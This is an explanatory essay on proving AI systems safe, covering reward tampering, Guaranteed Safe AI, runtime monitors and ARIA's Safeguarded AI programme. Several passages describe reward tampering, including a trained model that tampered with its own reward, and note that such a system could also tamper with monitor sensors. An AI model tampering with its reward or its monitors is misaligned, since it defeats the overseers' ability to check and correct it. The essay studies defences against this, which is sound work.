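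To test a change to the harness, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It calculates a lower bound on the improvement in reward, subtracts a correction for how much the change has shifted the results, and accepts the change only if the remainder is high enough. For each round it records the decision, how much of the error allowance it used, and various measurements. Sengupta calls this record a certificate, but unlike a model checker's certificate, it documents a statistical test of the reward, and checking it doesn't establish that the agent is safe.

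A separate test protects a simple reward model that scores the strategies. If the retrained scores are too far from a fixed reference, the system keeps the old scores. The reference is supposed to come from real human preferences, but none were available in the reported runs, so it treated all strategies as equally good. The test therefore guarded against any strong preference, including a correct one.

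The experiments provide little evidence about whether the guarantee works. With the full system, GPT-5.5 solved 34 of 52 software problems, compared with 29 for a control with the new methods switched off. But the main runs left out the test for harness changes because each round of it took about 90 minutes. When Sengupta ran that test alone, no changes passed, so the agent was effectively the same as the control, yet it solved 36 problems. Two runs of effectively the same configuration differed by seven problems, more than the full system's gain of five. Sengupta acknowledges that these are single runs.

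The theory is also incomplete. Each statistical method in SEA has a published proof, but Sengupta only conjectures that the guarantees still hold when the methods are combined and the agent influences its own data. Sengupta also notes that SEA's test may rationally go on rejecting changes forever, and a test that accepts nothing keeps the error rate at zero.

### Reward tampering

Reward tampering leaves the function r(s, a) unchanged but changes its inputs, the program that computes it, or its output. The Gödel machine is vulnerable to this because its usual utility function adds up the reward signals it receives. If its axioms imply that it can hold the reward signal at the maximum, a rewrite that does so is provably an improvement.

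In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model the problem by giving each state a true reward and an observed one, which can differ if a sensor or program is faulty. They find that traditional learning methods do badly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions. To see why, suppose the mug robot receives a reward of 10 whenever its smeared camera makes a broken mug look whole. Two explanations fit this equally well: the state is worth 10, or it is worth nothing and the camera is wrong. If the robot's only evidence about a state is the reward it observes there, it can't tell which explanation is right, however much experience it has.

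If a smear on a camera lens distorts its view of a mug, a second camera across the room or a person who comments on the state of the mug can give information that the smear doesn't affect. Everitt and colleagues show that with such richer data, a system can sometimes overcome systematic sensor errors completely.

A system could choose at random among high-reward options instead of always taking the best. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward of at least 9. The observed reward is correct in 99 of them, but the state with the highest observed reward, 10, is faulty and has a true reward of 0. A system that maximises observed reward chooses the faulty state. One that picks at random among the 100 chooses it 1% of the time, and its average true reward is at least 0.99 × 9 ≈ 8.9. This works only if faulty states are rare among the high-scoring ones. If 90 of the 100 were faulty, the random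 choice would land on a faulty state 90% of the time.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a system would have a reason to cause such faults. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, and give design principles that remove the incentive for each. A system has no incentive to tamper with the function if it evaluates possible futures with its current function, as the realistic chess player does. One approach to input tampering is to score the system's beliefs about the world instead of the raw sensor reading. A robot that covers its camera still believes that the mug is broken, so covering the camera does not increase its reward.

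These principles remove a system's motive to tamper, but they don't make tampering impossible. They apply to systems that plan well and have accurate beliefs, but a trained policy may tamper out of a habit that training happened to reward. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on hackable tasks, and it tampered with its own reward. A sensor can also fail on its own, and an outsider can edit the program, whatever the system's motives.

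### What a proof against tampering has to include

Most models of decision-making treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it acts on. A proof about tampering cannot assume that the agent is separate, because the robot's actions might affect the camera, the reward program and the memory.

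For the mug robot, the state would have to record whether the lens is clean, whether the reward program is the original one and what number the memory holds. The property to prove is that

number received by training = r(s, a)

at every step. A natural invariant is that the lens is clean, the program is unaltered and the memory holds the right number. We then have to check that every action the robot can physically take preserves it. If rushing to the sink can splash the lens, the check fails, and the designer has to move the camera or add a sensor that detects a dirty lens and withholds the reward.

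Existing methods could protect the reward program from tampering by other software. For instance, proofs about the seL4 kernel show that a program can't write to memory it has no permission to change, and the reward program could run in memory protected this way. The specification would then have to cover the permissions, including who may install a new reward function and how the machine confirms that a request is genuine. If too many people are authorised, one of them might tamper with the reward function, but if nobody is, mistakes can't be corrected.

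Hardware faults prevent an absolute guarantee. If a random fault changes the stored reward once in a billion steps on average, the chance of at least one wrong reward is about 63% after a billion steps. Storing three copies and taking a majority vote reduces this risk. If faults are independent and the machine repairs the copies after every step, two copies fail together about three times in 10¹⁸ steps, so the risk over a billion steps falls to about three in a billion. The calculation doesn't apply to deliberate tampering, because someone who can change one copy can probably change all three.

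For a language model that works as an agent on a computer, the list of relevant actions is much longer. It includes every command the model can run, every account it can reach and every message it can send to a person with permission to edit the reward program. If a proof omits one of these routes, it still holds for the formal model it uses, but the real system may be able to change its reward through that route.

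## The world model behind a guarantee, and the guaranteed safe AI proposal

A proof that nothing can falsify the mug robot's reward is only as reliable as its transition model. Every guarantee about effects in the world has this weakness, because some of the proof's premises have to describe the world. Even small mistakes in those premises can matter, since nearly any error in a transition model makes some change of policy look like an improvement when it lowers the return.

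David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want to make these premises an explicit part of the guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they argue that AI systems in dangerous roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone can't show they do.

### The definition

A *guaranteed safe* AI system, in their formal definition, has four parts:

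- A policy π, which gives the probability of each next action, based on all past observations and actions.
- A world model m, which takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A safety specification ψ, which gives every pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V, which computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a range of values.

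The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within limits that people have agreed to accept.

Suppose the mug robot's designer knows only that rushing breaks between 5% and 15% of mugs. The world model then contains every probability in that range, so the designer doesn't have to pick one. ψ can be the highest probability of a breakage that the model allows, which is 0.15 for "rush first" and 0 for "always carry". A verifier with loose bounds might return 0.1 to 0.2 for "rush first". If people accept at most 0.01, only "always carry" qualifies. Economists call uncertainty *Knightian* when nobody knows the probabilities.

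A reward function can serve as a specification only if it has a fixed maximum, because Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to satisfy the specification completely and then have no reason to keep optimizing. By far the most demanding part of their definition is the requirement that the world model include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

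The definition allows some assurances that are weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests. For example, a verifier may produce an estimate that approaches the true value only with unlimited computing time, so its answer after an hour may have no bound on its error.

### From no guarantee to full proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table groups their levels.

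| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0: assumptions hidden in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Weak | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 1–2: human judges, or plain-language rules that an AI interprets | 1–5: tests, from improvised ones to automated searches for failures |
| Intermediate | 2–3: models of cause and effect, partly or fully checked by experts | 3–5: formal rules for limited properties, or rules with learned or AI-written parts | 6–8: searches that would eventually cover every case, at best with a measure of what remains |
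| Strong | 4: a model proved consistent with the laws of physics | 6: hand-written rules for broad safety properties | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure |
| Strongest | 5: no model, because the claim holds in every possible world | 7: everything people want, in every context | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Some claims hold in every possible world. For example, a reward of 10 × tanh(z) never exceeds 10, whatever happens outside the computer. At the other extreme, a level 7 specification would amount to writing down the true reward, which nobody knows how to do. Level 10 matters less than it seems, because people can trust a proof they have never read if they have checked the program that verifies it, and that program can be a few hundred lines long.

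A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only how the system behaves in that simulator.

### A self-driving car

One of the applications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a self-driving car. Its specification is a *rulebook*, a set of rules ranked by priority. A designer can therefore put avoiding collisions strictly ahead of saving time, which no weighted sum of rewards can do. The rules apply to the whole car. A rule such as "keep at least this far from any object" is easy to write down, whereas nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels.

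The world model covers the car's other parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Experts write some of it, and the rest comes from data. The car also has *runtime monitors*, programs that check while it drives whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a shorter list of rules and a model with weaker assumptions.

In an invented example of how these parts work together, a car is travelling at 20 m/s at night and can detect obstacles up to 40 metres ahead. The main world model assumes that the brakes can slow it by at least 6 m/s², so it can stop in 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres, and a verifier can prove that it never hits a stationary obstacle. On ice the brakes slow it by only 2 m/s², so stopping takes 100 metres. A backup system that allows for ice has to keep the speed below √(2 × 2 × 40) ≈ 12.6 m/s.

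If the monitor detects the ice only when the wheels slip, the car travels another 60 metres before it slows to 12.6 m/s, and neither proof covers that stretch. If a sensor detects the ice 30 metres in advance, the car can slow down early enough that it can always stop within 40 metres. The monitor therefore has to predict that an assumption is about to fail, and the guarantee then also depends on that prediction.

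### Proofs about the physical world

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for the threats that matter most. A verifier needs rules, and biology has no complete set of them. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter precisely, but nobody can calculate from those laws how a human body will react to a new virus. Engineers' models rely on approximations and measured values instead. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on what human cells contain.

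Data about the starting state is therefore a further obstacle. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple bacterial cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

But a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys the equation

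m d²x/dt² = −kx,

where x is its distance from the resting point. If v is its speed, its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With k = 100 newtons per metre and at most 2 joules of energy, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever. The proof needs only an upper limit on the energy, so nobody has to measure the exact starting position. Friction doesn't spoil it, because friction only removes energy, but someone who pushes the weight does. For a system made of people and neural networks, nobody knows of a conserved quantity as convenient as energy.

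A proof can still account for people's behaviour if the model is cautious enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in each case, without predicting which will happen. Take a delivery robot that moves at 1 m/s and needs half a second to stop, and assume that a pedestrian can run in any direction at up to 3 m/s. No policy can prevent all contact, because a pedestrian can run into a parked robot, so the designer has to settle for "the robot has stopped before any contact". While it brakes, the robot covers 0.25 metres and the pedestrian up to 1.5, so it has to start braking whenever someone is within 1.75 metres. The robot is then provably safe in the stated sense. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more believable, but it also makes the robot less useful. In a corridor two metres wide, this robot would have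 to stop nearly every time somebody walked past.

A guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the policy provably satisfies a specification for n steps in the model, then it satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A system that makes one decision a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. Keeping this probability at 99% over that year requires ε to be below about 3 in 10 billion. Like any bound with a fixed risk per step, this one can't support a permanent guarantee. It also doesn't show how anyone would establish ε for a model of a city street.

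Critics also point to the lack of precedents. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs covered only faults in the code. Nobody proved that the landing would succeed, and a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. The usual reply is that people cross bridges without worrying. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that mathematical models can make physical structures very safe, but weaker evidence for proofs about AI. An AI might search for conditions its designers overlooked, which a bridge can't do, and 0.4% is a measured failure rate rather than a proven bound.

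How far these objections apply depends on what someone is trying to prove. For a machine that makes DNA to order, proving that no sequence it produces could ever harm anyone would require biological knowledge we don't have. Proving that it rejects every order containing a 50-letter stretch from a list of known pathogens is an ordinary software problem, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among its easier targets. This narrower guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list, or a customer who orders 40-letter pieces and joins them together. The critics' objection applies in full to the paper's own, more ambitious application example, which calls for a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

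### Solving the problem or moving it

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to the three-part scheme as a whole. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs against stated properties, and likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. Hatfield-Dodds argues that relying on a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend that effort directly on working out what could go wrong.

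Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because a system can carry out one dangerous plan without a model that is right about every route to harm, which a proof of safety needs. The system's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

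Moving the problem to the world model helps when that model is simpler than the policy. The rules of chess fit on a page and are much simpler than a policy that plays well, so it is much easier to check a program's moves against the rules than to understand how it chose them. A computer network is similar, since people designed its rules and wrote them down. For a human body or an economy, the model may be harder to get right than the policy.

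Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, has far too many to verify. The guaranteed safe approach can avoid this problem by verifying each output before it takes effect, much as a shield does. But to verify a chatbot's advice, the checker would have to predict what the user will do with it.

Another proposal is to have AI write verified software and use it in place of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so people will keep using machine learning and still have to deal with its risks. Restricting AI to answering questions wouldn't last either, because anyone can put such a tool in a loop that carries out the actions it recommends.

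By late 2026, AI had written proofs about more than a hundred software libraries. This counts against critics' prediction that AI would make little difference to formal verification until it was too late to matter. But those proofs concern code, and the critics had always considered world models and specifications the harder part.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, runs a programme based on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks its outputs against a specification before they take effect.

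ARIA has since cancelled a competition to fund a team that would have trained AI specially for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the training to software tools.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that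 test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents.

Most of the remaining work is on the tools. The researchers want a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. They also want a database, for use by AI agents, that can reject any new statement submitted without a proof. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people still have to take on trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is about helping people write and review them. Another part addresses a practical problem raised by critics, which is how a buyer or regulator can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

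The plan's goal is to finish demonstrations before the programme ends in 2027, and it reports none so far. Its main precedent is an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which the verified seL4 kernel and other components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered the helicopter's software but not its flight.

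ARIA says it made the changes because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so it isn't conceding that the world can't be modelled. Energy, transport and medical devices remain on its list for later. But the programme has moved first to the domain where world models are easiest to write, as its critics would have advised.

In 2025, an international group of researchers judged that these methods could not yet give strong assurances about frontier systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still describes them as neither common nor practical for such systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It expects AI coding agents to make such proofs affordable for much of the infrastructure around AI, but acknowledges that they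 can't remove every risk.

### Verification as continuing calibration

Most of the proofs described so far apply to a finished policy and a fixed model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes to keep checking the model against reality for as long as the system runs. The agent learns a world model from experience, and a verifier repeatedly assesses whether the policy meets its specification in the model and how far the model can be trusted in each part of the environment, so the certificate changes as the data change.

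Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with people or vehicles. After training mostly in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that seems to offer a higher reward. Its model predicts no danger there, but only because the robot has hardly ever used the shortcut and has never met the forklifts that drive through it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified.

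One way to make that decision is to keep every world model consistent with the data and approve a change only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose the robot has made 30,000 trips through the corridor and 20 through the shortcut, all without a collision. With 95% confidence, the risk per trip is below 0.01% in the corridor but could be as high as 14% in the shortcut. If the limit is 0.1%, only the corridor meets it in every remaining model.

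The shortcut would need about 3,000 clean trips to pass. Delgrange suggests that the verifier could direct the robot to collect data where its guarantee is weakest, but sending the robot through the shortcut 3,000 times means taking the risk that the certificate is supposed to exclude. The robot would have to learn about the shortcut more safely, for example at very low speed or from a camera on the wall.

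Data can also go out of date. Say the model predicts a forklift in the corridor on 1% of trips, and the robot then meets one on 6 of its next 50. If the model were right, this would happen in only about one in 90,000 sets of 50 trips, so the monitor should withdraw the certificate. The robot can then slow down or wait while the verifier builds a new model. But a monitor can't detect a change that leaves no trace before the accident, such as a forklift that turns into the corridor for the first time just as the robot arrives.

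Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and several parts are missing. Methods that approve only provable improvements need a lot of data and don't yet scale to general environments. Existing estimates of a model's error usually assume that the data stay the same or that the agent has explored everywhere, and neither assumption holds for a system that keeps learning.

### "Valid while these conditions hold"

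The water tank shows what a conditional guarantee looks like for a reward function. Its proof assumed that the level never rises by more than 2 in one step. We can put this assumption into the theorem:

if no rise so far has exceeded 2, the reward is at least 1.

This statement is as permanent as any other theorem. Only the evidence that its condition is true can become outdated, and a monitor can check whether the condition still holds by measuring each rise.

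Suppose a burst pipe makes the level rise by 3. If the level goes from 5 to 8, the reward is still 2, and the monitor has time to close a valve before the property fails. If it goes from 7 to 10, the reward drops to 0 in the same step, so the warning comes too late. A designer can prevent this by making the tank drain whenever the level is 7 or more, instead of 8 or more. A single rise of 3 then takes the level to 9 at most, so the reward is still at least 1 when the alarm sounds. A monitored guarantee needs a margin large enough to cover the time between when an assumption fails and when the system responds.

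In return, the designer can use a less pessimistic model. The delivery robot had to brake for anyone within 1.75 metres because every pedestrian might run at 3 m/s. If the designer can assume a speed of 1.5 m/s while the robot's sensors detect only people walking, a braking distance of 1 metre is enough, and the robot can pass people in many places where it had to stop before. But somebody a metre away who suddenly starts running may reach the robot before it has stopped.

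Conditions also let people limit how long they rely on a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each proof is then easier because it covers fewer steps. People also get a regular chance to correct a specification they no longer agree with, which a permanent guarantee would not give them. But renewal reduces the risk only if someone has updated the model in the meantime, because repeating the same proof with the same mistaken assumption gives the same answer.

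A permanent guarantee would need no monitoring, while a conditional one depends on working sensors, a tested backup and people who will act on an alarm. For example, if a system that balances a power grid loses its certificate on a winter evening, the operator has to choose between running it without a guarantee and switching to a backup that may serve fewer homes. A system that can tamper with its reward could also tamper with the monitor's sensors, so the monitor needs the same protection as the reward program.
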